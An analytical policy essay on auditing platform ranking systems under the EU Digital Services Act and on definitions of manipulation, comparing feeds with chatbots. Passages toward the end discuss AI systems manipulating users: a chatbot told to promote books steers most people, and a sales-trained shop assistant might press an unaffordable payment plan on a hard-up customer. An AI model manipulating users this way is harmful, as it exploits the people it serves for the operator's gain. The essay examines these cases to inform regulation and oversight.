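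A browser extension can record more, including items that people saw but didn't click. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) used one to examine whether Amazon favours its own brands. Participants installed the extension and shopped as usual while it recorded their search results. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that looked similar in the data, and their advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products.

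The Markup, an American news outlet, had found something similar in 2021 with automated searches for 3,492 popular product queries. In about seven cases out of ten, knowing only whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive was enough to predict whether it came first. Amazon said it did not favour its own brands in search results.

These audits can't rule out an innocent explanation. Suppose two pairs of headphones have the same price and rating, but Amazon's own pair ranks third and a rival's ranks ninth. Amazon may be favouring its brand, or customers may return the rival's pair more often. Amazon could help test this by rerunning the ranking without brand ownership data. Even then, the formula might favour something Amazon's products usually have, such as storage in its warehouses, much as airline booking systems could favour large networks without using airlines' names.

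Donating data can also compromise other people's privacy. A donated social media feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part, whereas a shopper's search results reveal little about anyone else.

### Access to platforms' own data

Researchers used to get much of their data through services that platforms offered voluntarily. X ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that many audits of YouTube relied on a data service that YouTube no longer offers.

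Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to access data from the largest services. For public data, such as posts and view counts, they apply directly to the platform. X's failings on public data access contributed to its fine in December 2025. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failings and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

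The process for internal data is longer. Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough. They then apply through a national regulator and show that they belong to a research institution, have no commercial interest, can store the data securely and are studying a systemic risk. The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland, decides on the request. If it approves it, the platform can still ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets.

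Access to platforms' internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act could provide evidence that test accounts and donated data can't, and researchers have asked for the results of platforms' A/B tests in particular. So far, this access route has produced no audits. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any requests for internal data.

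Demand has also been lower than expected. In a 2025 survey, 103 researchers planned to make a total of 602 requests within a year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* (2025). The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the process opened.

One team applied for TikTok data on the first day, 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator turned the team down in February on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the applicants had not proved their status as researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the process, so inexperience can't fully explain the refusal.

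Strict checks are reasonable for some data, such as viewing histories, which could reveal a person's illness or sexuality. Platforms argue that researchers may handle such records carelessly, although Weller pointed out that the same companies sell data to paying customers. A/B test results raise fewer privacy concerns because they can be published as averages for large groups, but they are probably more commercially sensitive, since competitors would learn from them which changes keep people on the app.

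### What the yearly risk reports leave out

The platforms' own risk assessments could include such results without giving anyone access to the underlying data. But *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out that the DSA doesn't specify how to carry out the assessments or which indicators to use. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed the second round of reports and found no baseline figures, no measures of how much the ranking amplifies particular content, and no comparisons with a different ranking. They call recommender systems the "least assessable" part of the reports.

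Suppose a platform reports that 0.5% of views go to videos about extreme dieting. Its ranking might have raised that share from 0.2% or cut it from 1%, and a reader can't tell which from that figure alone. Results from the platform's A/B tests could help.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined platforms' risk assessment reports from 2023 to 2025. It concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) that the reports in their current form are unlikely to make platforms meaningfully accountable.

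The newest risk reports show that official guidance can change what companies write. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) tracks four topics across 12 services: the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting children, age checks, generative AI and scams. It finds that most reports now compare the company's protection of children with those guidelines, but that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. If the Commission specified the figures it wanted on ranking, companies would probably supply them, but they might then tune their feeds to improve those figures and neglect harms that nobody measured.

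### What the paid auditors could test

Auditors can read internal documents and code, so they could learn much more than an outsider, but the companies they audit pay them. In the first round of audits, in 2024, all 19 services except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Failing to comply with a single mandatory provision was enough for a negative opinion, so the result does not necessarily indicate serious or widespread failures.

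The opinions on individual duties were much more favorable. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 79% were positive in the second round and 15% were positive with comments. Only 6% were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The figures come from KPMG, which audits some of the platforms. They exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion, so part of the improvement may come from difficult duties dropping out of the count.

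In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give opinions on whether the platforms had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, explains that an association of audit firms had advised this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors hadn't seen. The argument is partly convincing, but following it means auditors give the least scrutiny to the platforms under most suspicion. Elsewhere, auditors mostly checked that a documented process existed.

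X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the exception, giving negative opinions partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected the risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Companies may change auditors for good reasons, but the possibility of losing a client gives every auditor an incentive to be lenient.

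Auditors also had to check that users could choose between versions of the recommender system. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) and *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compare how auditors did this in the first round of audits.

| Service | What the auditor did | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | How much difference the options made |
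| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that users could find and change the option | How the change affected what users saw |
| Pinterest | Read the model's documentation and code | What users saw after opting out of profiling |
| TikTok | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system | Whether the options worked all year |
| X | Planned tests but lacked the resources to run them | Whether the options worked |

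TikTok's auditor admitted the limits of its evidence and reached a negative conclusion, while YouTube's auditor gave no figures and reached a positive one. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who are open about such limits report worse results for the platform. They propose that auditors also use test accounts. An auditor with access to the platform's code could use it, for example, to check whether the platform treats test accounts like real ones.

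### How many people use feed controls

The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish how many people choose the feed without profiling, so most evidence comes from similar controls. When Twitter made a ranked timeline its default in 2016, it reported that a low single-digit percentage of users opted out. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to its parental controls. That was 2% of its roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States.

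Low take-up of a control may mean that people are happy with the default, that they never found the control, or that their setting didn't last. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, in a preliminary ruling, to make the feed without profiling easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from switching people back to the profiled feed. Meta's auditor had earlier found the option "directly and easily accessible". Platforms partly define that standard themselves. For Pinterest it meant one click from a pop-up, while TikTok's definition was redacted from the public report.

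The EU's data protection authorities have since asked platforms to do more. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) says that platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling and honour their choice. Platforms should also stop collecting data to profile a user while the feed without profiling is on.

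User controls can have little effect even when people use them. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation analysed data donated by 22,722 YouTube users. It found that "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations and that the most effective control, blocking a channel, prevented 43%. In TikTok's own test, a screen-time tool for teenagers cut average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

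If these figures are a guide, few people would use the off switch in the proposed DFA. If 40 of every 100 users would rather not have autoplay but only 3 find the switch and use it, the other 37 keep a feature they don't want. If autoplay were off by default, many people who like it might not bother to turn it on, so the better default depends on which group is larger and how much each one loses. Asking everyone on first use would avoid much of this problem. Regulators could also require platforms to publish how many people see a switch, how many use it and how many still have it set that way a month later, which would reveal no trade secrets.

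In the United States, Meta agreed in August 2026 to default time limits for teenagers as part of a settlement that still needed court approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to independently verify whether such measures work.

### What outsiders can inspect in a chatbot

A chatbot is much easier to test. To find out whether the shop's chatbot favours its most profitable headphones, someone could ask the same question in 600 new conversations, adding in half of them that the customer is in a hurry. If that addition raised the share of replies recommending that pair from 20% to 30%, a test of this size would detect the difference about four times out of five.

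A feed's selection depends on what the account has watched before and on what everyone else is watching that day, so an auditor can't test it by repeating a question. Kaplan and colleagues had to create six new accounts for each of their 15 runs and operate the comparison accounts at the same time.

The difficulty, though, comes from the system's use of people's past behaviour and has little to do with whether it converses. The Markup could repeat searches on Amazon much as a tester repeats questions to a chatbot. A chatbot that remembers its users is harder to test, because a new account may get different answers from a long-standing one. Transcripts also don't reveal a chatbot's objective, so an auditor would still need internal records.

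The EU has already applied its rules for large ranking systems to one chatbot. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. The Digital Services Act has no separate category for AI services, and ChatGPT can search the web. The listing requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, as Google does for its search engine.

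## Tests for when influence calls for oversight

Every list of hotels has to put one first. When Expedia showed visitors hotels in random order, those near the top still got more clicks, although nobody was trying to promote them. A law covering any ordering that changes what people choose would therefore cover every list, including telephone directories. A useful test has to identify the influence that people have good reason to object to. Philosophers and legal scholars have mostly tried to do this using the idea of manipulation.

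### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion removes every acceptable option but one. A person who is persuaded or coerced knows what is going on, but the target of manipulation doesn't.

Their example is a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him tempt him without manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, and he stays sober after reading them, they have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

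Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden when it defeats people's reasonable assumptions about why they see what they see. This test doesn't require people to understand everything that affects their choices, which nobody does. Smokers can guess why a cigarette packet carries a gruesome picture, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for it to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same reasoning, a hotel site exerts a hidden influence when it labels its results "recommended" but ranks them by commission, but not when it lists them alphabetically.

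Guilt trips are the usual counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) use them this way in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, though they accept hiddenness as a good rough sign of manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who recognises a guilt trip has either given in to a bad reason or faced coercion. That answer is consistent, but awkward for feeds. It implies that an app hasn't manipulated someone who knows the company designed it to keep them watching and is still scrolling at two in the morning.

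The definition also requires that someone intends the influence to be hidden, which would excuse a sign-up screen that won an A/B test because it confused people, if nobody planned the confusion. Susser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by focusing on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. That would cover a company that kept the screen after learning that it won by confusing people.

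### Bypassed deliberation

Sunstein (2015) argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage their ability to reflect and deliberate. The influence needn't be hidden, so guilt trips can count. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, while a warning about deer on a remote road clearly isn't. Sunstein considers it a borderline case to redesign a website to attract customers to its most expensive products. Regulators of online shops would need to classify such redesigns, but they can't use this definition to do so until someone decides how much deliberation is sufficient.

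Sunstein himself gives a counterexample. People rightly make some judgments automatically, such as whether a dish looks appetising. Using vivid pictures to change those judgments might be manipulative, even though nobody needed to deliberate. Choosing to watch the next 15-second video is similar, since hardly anyone deliberates about it or should. Whether to spend the whole evening on videos does deserve some thought, but a feed never prompts users to consider it. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein says manipulation can now get people to engage with social media for hours.

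Sunstein thinks the law rarely deals with manipulation as such because it has so many shades, and because societies that value free markets and free expression find it hard to regulate. Posner disagrees about the history in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, arguing that courts and regulators have always treated manipulation as an indirect form of fraud, in which the manipulator notices a victim's mistaken assumption and takes advantage of it. Posner's definition is narrower and would be easier to apply in court. It covers Trivago's green price, which visitors mistook for the best offer, but not a feed whose users have no mistaken beliefs about it.

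### Personalised nudging

Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, focuses more on how a system adapts. A speed hump is a fixed nudge that slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. A hypernudge uses data to keep rearranging each person's options in response to their behaviour and to population-wide trends. Yeung's examples include search results. She finds such systems more troubling than speed humps partly because one company can influence millions of people at once, and she doubts that notices and consent forms make this legitimate. Mills (2022) later defined hypernudges by their personalisation, real-time adjustment and hiddenness.

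Google Maps, another of Yeung's examples, is a good counterexample. It follows the driver's position, uses live traffic data and recalculates the route after a missed turn. It adapts as quickly as any feed, but most drivers welcome this because they chose the destination, whereas a feed's operator chooses the feed's goal. Yeung's account also doesn't cover Amazon's six-click cancellation process, which would have obstructed members just as much without personalisation. How closely a system adapts to people therefore affects how strongly it can influence them, but doesn't determine whether anyone should object.

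### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask how a system could manipulate people without its designers intending it to. They describe four possible components of manipulation and the difficulties with each, but don't settle on one definition.

| Component | When it is present | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
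| Incentive | Influencing people would raise the system's reward in training | An untrained system that acts at random could manipulate someone by pure chance |
| Intent | The system's behaviour looks like reasoning or planning towards an objective | A system tries a harmful tactic once, to collect data, and doesn't repeat it |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Users know that a feed is personalised, but not how its operator trained it |
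| Harm | The person would have been better off overall without the influence | An organ-donor default does good but relies on people's inertia |

Some researchers have proposed defining manipulation as any intentional influence, whether or not it causes harm. Carroll and colleagues reply with the counterexample of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such software is useful only if it changes what students believe, and students can ask for that influence.

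Intent causes regulators the most trouble because nobody agrees on how to measure it in software. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests either attributing intent to a system based on its designers' aims or replacing intent with foreseeable effects, as negligence law does. Financial law shows that both approaches are workable. According to Carroll and colleagues, the United States punishes market manipulation only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. Foreseeability seems the better choice for ranking systems and interfaces because it doesn't require anyone to decide what a ranking model intends, and a company that has run an A/B test already knows a good deal about what its design does.

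### Seven tests a regulator could apply

Legislators can write a law without a complete theory of manipulation if its tests are questions that an authority can answer. The accounts above and existing laws suggest seven such questions.

1. Direct interaction: does the system hold an exchange with a person, as a chatbot does?
2. Deception: does it give people a false impression, or exploit one that the operator knows they have?
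3. Material distortion: does it substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that some of them decide differently?
4. Likely harm: will it probably leave people worse off than a realistic alternative would?
5. Vulnerable users: does it put some people at greater risk because of their age, health or circumstances?
6. Scale: does it reach a large number of people?
7. Unendorsed learning: does it adapt to behaviour that users, when asked, say they would rather avoid?

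An authority can answer the questions about interaction and scale by looking at the product and its user numbers. Distortion is harder to assess, especially with personalisation. The usual test in consumer law is how a reasonable or average person would respond to a page, but there may be no single page that the average person saw. Carroll and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Lauren Willis that companies may generate too many versions to monitor them all or recover them later.

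Who counts as vulnerable depends on how broadly the law defines vulnerability. Under the proposed DFA, it could result from a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgment, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Ordinary tiredness at midnight may not be serious enough for the DFA, although a feed could benefit from it every night. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising omits the ban.

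The test of unendorsed learning requires evidence about what users want. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them later whether they approve of any change. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on one version of a feed and regret 6 of them, then spend 36 minutes on a new version and regret 11. Regretted time accounts for five of the six extra minutes. If the company keeps the new version because people watch for longer, its system has learned from behaviour that users don't endorse.

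Such answers aren't conclusive. A platform has a financial interest in how it words the question, and someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. People whose tastes the feed has already changed may approve of the result, which is a reason to ask beforehand as well as afterwards.

### Five systems compared

The table assumes each system has tens of millions of users. The hotel site doesn't mention commission, and its staff set the ranking formula by hand. Teenagers use the video feed. The cancellation pages are accurately labelled but long, and the company keeps whichever version loses the fewest subscribers. A shop owns the chat assistant and trains it on replies that led to sales.

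| Test | Alphabetical list | Hotel ranking weighted by commission | Short-video feed trained on watch time | Cancellation flow tuned by A/B tests | Chat assistant that recommends products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interaction | No | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Deception | No | Disputed | No | No | Disputed |
| Material distortion | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Likely harm | No | Yes, small | Disputed | Yes, small | Disputed |
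| Vulnerable users | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unendorsed learning | No | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Only the chat assistant clearly meets the direct interaction test, and it might be entirely harmless. The test misses the cancellation flow, which meets more of the other tests than any other system does. The scale test is too broad, because even the alphabetical list meets it. Large scale is a reason to look at a system sooner or more closely, but not a sign that anything is wrong.

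Whether the hotel ranking deceives people depends on what they assume. Some visitors will take the first hotel for the best one, while others expect a travel site to favour whoever pays it. Trivago had promised to find the best price, but if a site makes no such promise, an authority would probably need to survey visitors about what they believe. Distortion depends on how far the commission moves a hotel. A drop from first place to second makes little difference, but few people will consider a hotel that drops to the fifth page.

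Whether a feed interacts directly with users is disputed. The Commission's guidelines say that recommender systems don't, but the feed responds to every swipe. Whether it distorts behaviour depends on whether the legal test applies to the choice of each video or to the whole evening. Experiments have found no average effect on wellbeing, but they could have missed serious harm to a few people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that trivial losses, such as not getting round to the laundry, can add up to years of mindless scrolling, but this argument is sound only for the hours people regret.

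The only dispute about the cancellation flow concerns vulnerable users. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, mild dark patterns worked better on less educated people. A company usually doesn't know which of its customers are less educated, so the dispute is over whether it is enough that the company could foresee the effect on them as a group.

Most of the answers for the chat assistant depend on what it has learned to say. Shoppers may take it for an impartial adviser, or they may expect it to sell to them as a salesperson would. In the experiment with books, a chatbot that gave neutral descriptions steered people hardly more than a search page did, while one instructed to promote certain books steered a majority. An assistant that learns from sales could fall anywhere between the two, and the harm it does could vary as widely. If a customer mentions that money is tight, it might suggest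 a cheaper product or a payment plan the customer can't afford. A purchase is better evidence of what someone wants than a minute of watching, because it costs money, but the shop would have to count returns and complaints to find out which purchases people regret.

A duty to measure effects can have a lower threshold than a ban or fine. When a large service trains on watch time or on failed attempts to cancel, an authority could presume unendorsed learning and require the company to measure the effects. The company could rebut the presumption with good survey evidence. Bans and fines need proof of something worse, such as deception, distortion or harm.

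### Which duties carry over to a feed

| Duty on interactive AI | Would it work for a feed? |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | No point; users already know that software picks the posts |
| Disclose whom an agent acts for | In another form: disclose payments and the main aim of the ranking |
| Get approval before an agent buys something | No point; a feed buys nothing |
| Respond to signs of suicide risk | In another form: interrupt runs of similar videos and offer help |
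| Remind users to take a break | Unchanged |
| Limit children's daily use and switch off notifications by default | Unchanged |
| Keep no memory of a child's past conversations by default | In another form: ignore older viewing history |
| Assess risks to children before release and submit to audits | In another form: cover objectives and experiments |
| Avoid flattering users or claiming human emotions | No point; a feed doesn't speak |
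| Let users leave without trying to prolong the conversation | In another form: no prompts or notifications that call people back |
| Keep engagement from overriding safety guardrails | In another form: set limits on harm that tuning may not exceed |
| Avoid making addiction or psychological control a goal | In another form: cover foreseeable effects as well |
| Register the algorithm | Unchanged |
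| Assess the risk of harmful manipulation | In another form: study the feed and its tuning, not only the model |

A duty may apply to recommender systems unchanged and still do little good. A break reminder on a feed would be easy to require but might not help much, since TikTok's screen-time tool for teenagers hardly reduced their use. A default time limit is more promising, though the service would need to know which of its users are children.

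The duty on suicide risk needs the most care. A chatbot can respond to what a user has just written, whereas a feed would have to infer distress from what the user watches. Someone who watches 30 videos about grief may be in danger, or may have lost a parent and find the videos comforting. Inferring a person's mental health would also give the platform more sensitive data about them. Breaking up long runs of such videos for everyone would avoid this inference, but it would also interrupt people who find them helpful.

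Pre-release assessments are harder to apply to a feed, whose weights may change every day, than to a chatbot with recognisable versions, because it is difficult to decide what counts as a release. An assessment could instead cover the metric the company is trying to raise, the harms its experiments must measure and the results that would stop an experiment. The company could also keep a small random group of users on a feed that ignores watch time and compare them with other users after a year. This would show the combined effect of hundreds of changes that are each too small to assess.

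### The case for separate rules

The free speech objection applies mainly to duties that change the order of posts, since American courts may treat that order as a platform's own expression. A duty to measure effects and report averages leaves the platform free to rank as it likes, though a company can still challenge the duty as compelled speech, an issue Sunstein discusses in connection with graphic health warnings. But a chatbot's operator might raise both objections too, so free speech is a better argument for keeping duties light than for giving ranking systems and chatbots separate duties.

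A more practical difficulty is the cost of assessing every ranking experiment. If a platform ran 2,000 a year and each took a specialist two weeks to assess, the work would occupy about 90 people full time. Meta could afford that but a new competitor couldn't, and most of the experiments would test tiny changes. One yearly comparison with a control group would cost far less. A threshold based on user numbers would also exempt small sites, such as a gardening forum that ranks threads by number of replies.

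Broad rules might also cover things that nobody wants to regulate. ITIF makes this complaint about addictive design, asking whether books and television would count. The test of unendorsed learning excludes a printed book, which can't adapt to its reader, and a maths tutor whose students want to learn. Television is less clear, because producers study their ratings and some viewers regret staying up for another episode. A threshold based on how quickly and closely a system adapts to individuals would exclude ordinary broadcasts, but probably not a streaming service's recommendations.

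Finally, much of the law already exists. Large technology companies made this argument against the DFA, and EPC says it has only "surface appeal". It is fairly convincing for the largest platforms in Europe, because the DSA already requires them to assess their recommender systems and an assessment under AI law would mostly duplicate that work. The argument is weaker for shops that sell their own stock and for services below the DSA's size threshold. The DFA would cover many of them, including streaming services and booking sites, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). But the DFA isn't law yet, and its rules on addictive features don't mention ranking.

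### The case for common rules

Products that combine a conversation with a ranking are the best reason for common rules. Suppose an online shop's chat assistant describes three pairs of headphones fairly, but a ranking system picked those three for their profit margins. An auditor of the conversation would find nothing wrong, and an auditor of the ranking might also be satisfied, because shoppers on a results page can scroll past the first three. Shoppers in the chat can't do that, so combining the two removes the safeguard that made the ranking acceptable. Defenders of separate rules could reply that two authorities can share their findings, as long as one is responsible for testing the whole product.

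Separate rules also encourage companies to redesign their products to avoid them. A shop could replace its chatbot with buttons marked "cheaper" and "better quality" that only reorder a list. It would then have no chatbot to label, but it could still use the same customer data to favour the same products. The DFA's ban on undermining compliance might not prevent this, because it protects the DFA's own digital rules, not the AI Act's notice. But such evasion doesn't always harm consumers. If the chatbot was as persuasive as the promotional one in the book experiment, the shop would lose much of its power to steer customers by removing it.

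The argument from equal protection compares the harm to users. A 14-year-old awake at two in the morning loses the same sleep whether the cause is a companion chatbot or a video feed, so it is hard to justify a default time limit for one and not the other. The DFA's off switch already applies to both. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal as a whole respects technological neutrality, the principle that the law should treat the same practice alike whatever technology a company uses. Equal protection doesn't require identical duties, though. A regulator may need to bar the chatbot from pleading with the teenager to stay and the feed from weighting watch time so heavily. It could hold both companies to the same outcome, such as less use at night among children, while allowing different means of achieving it.
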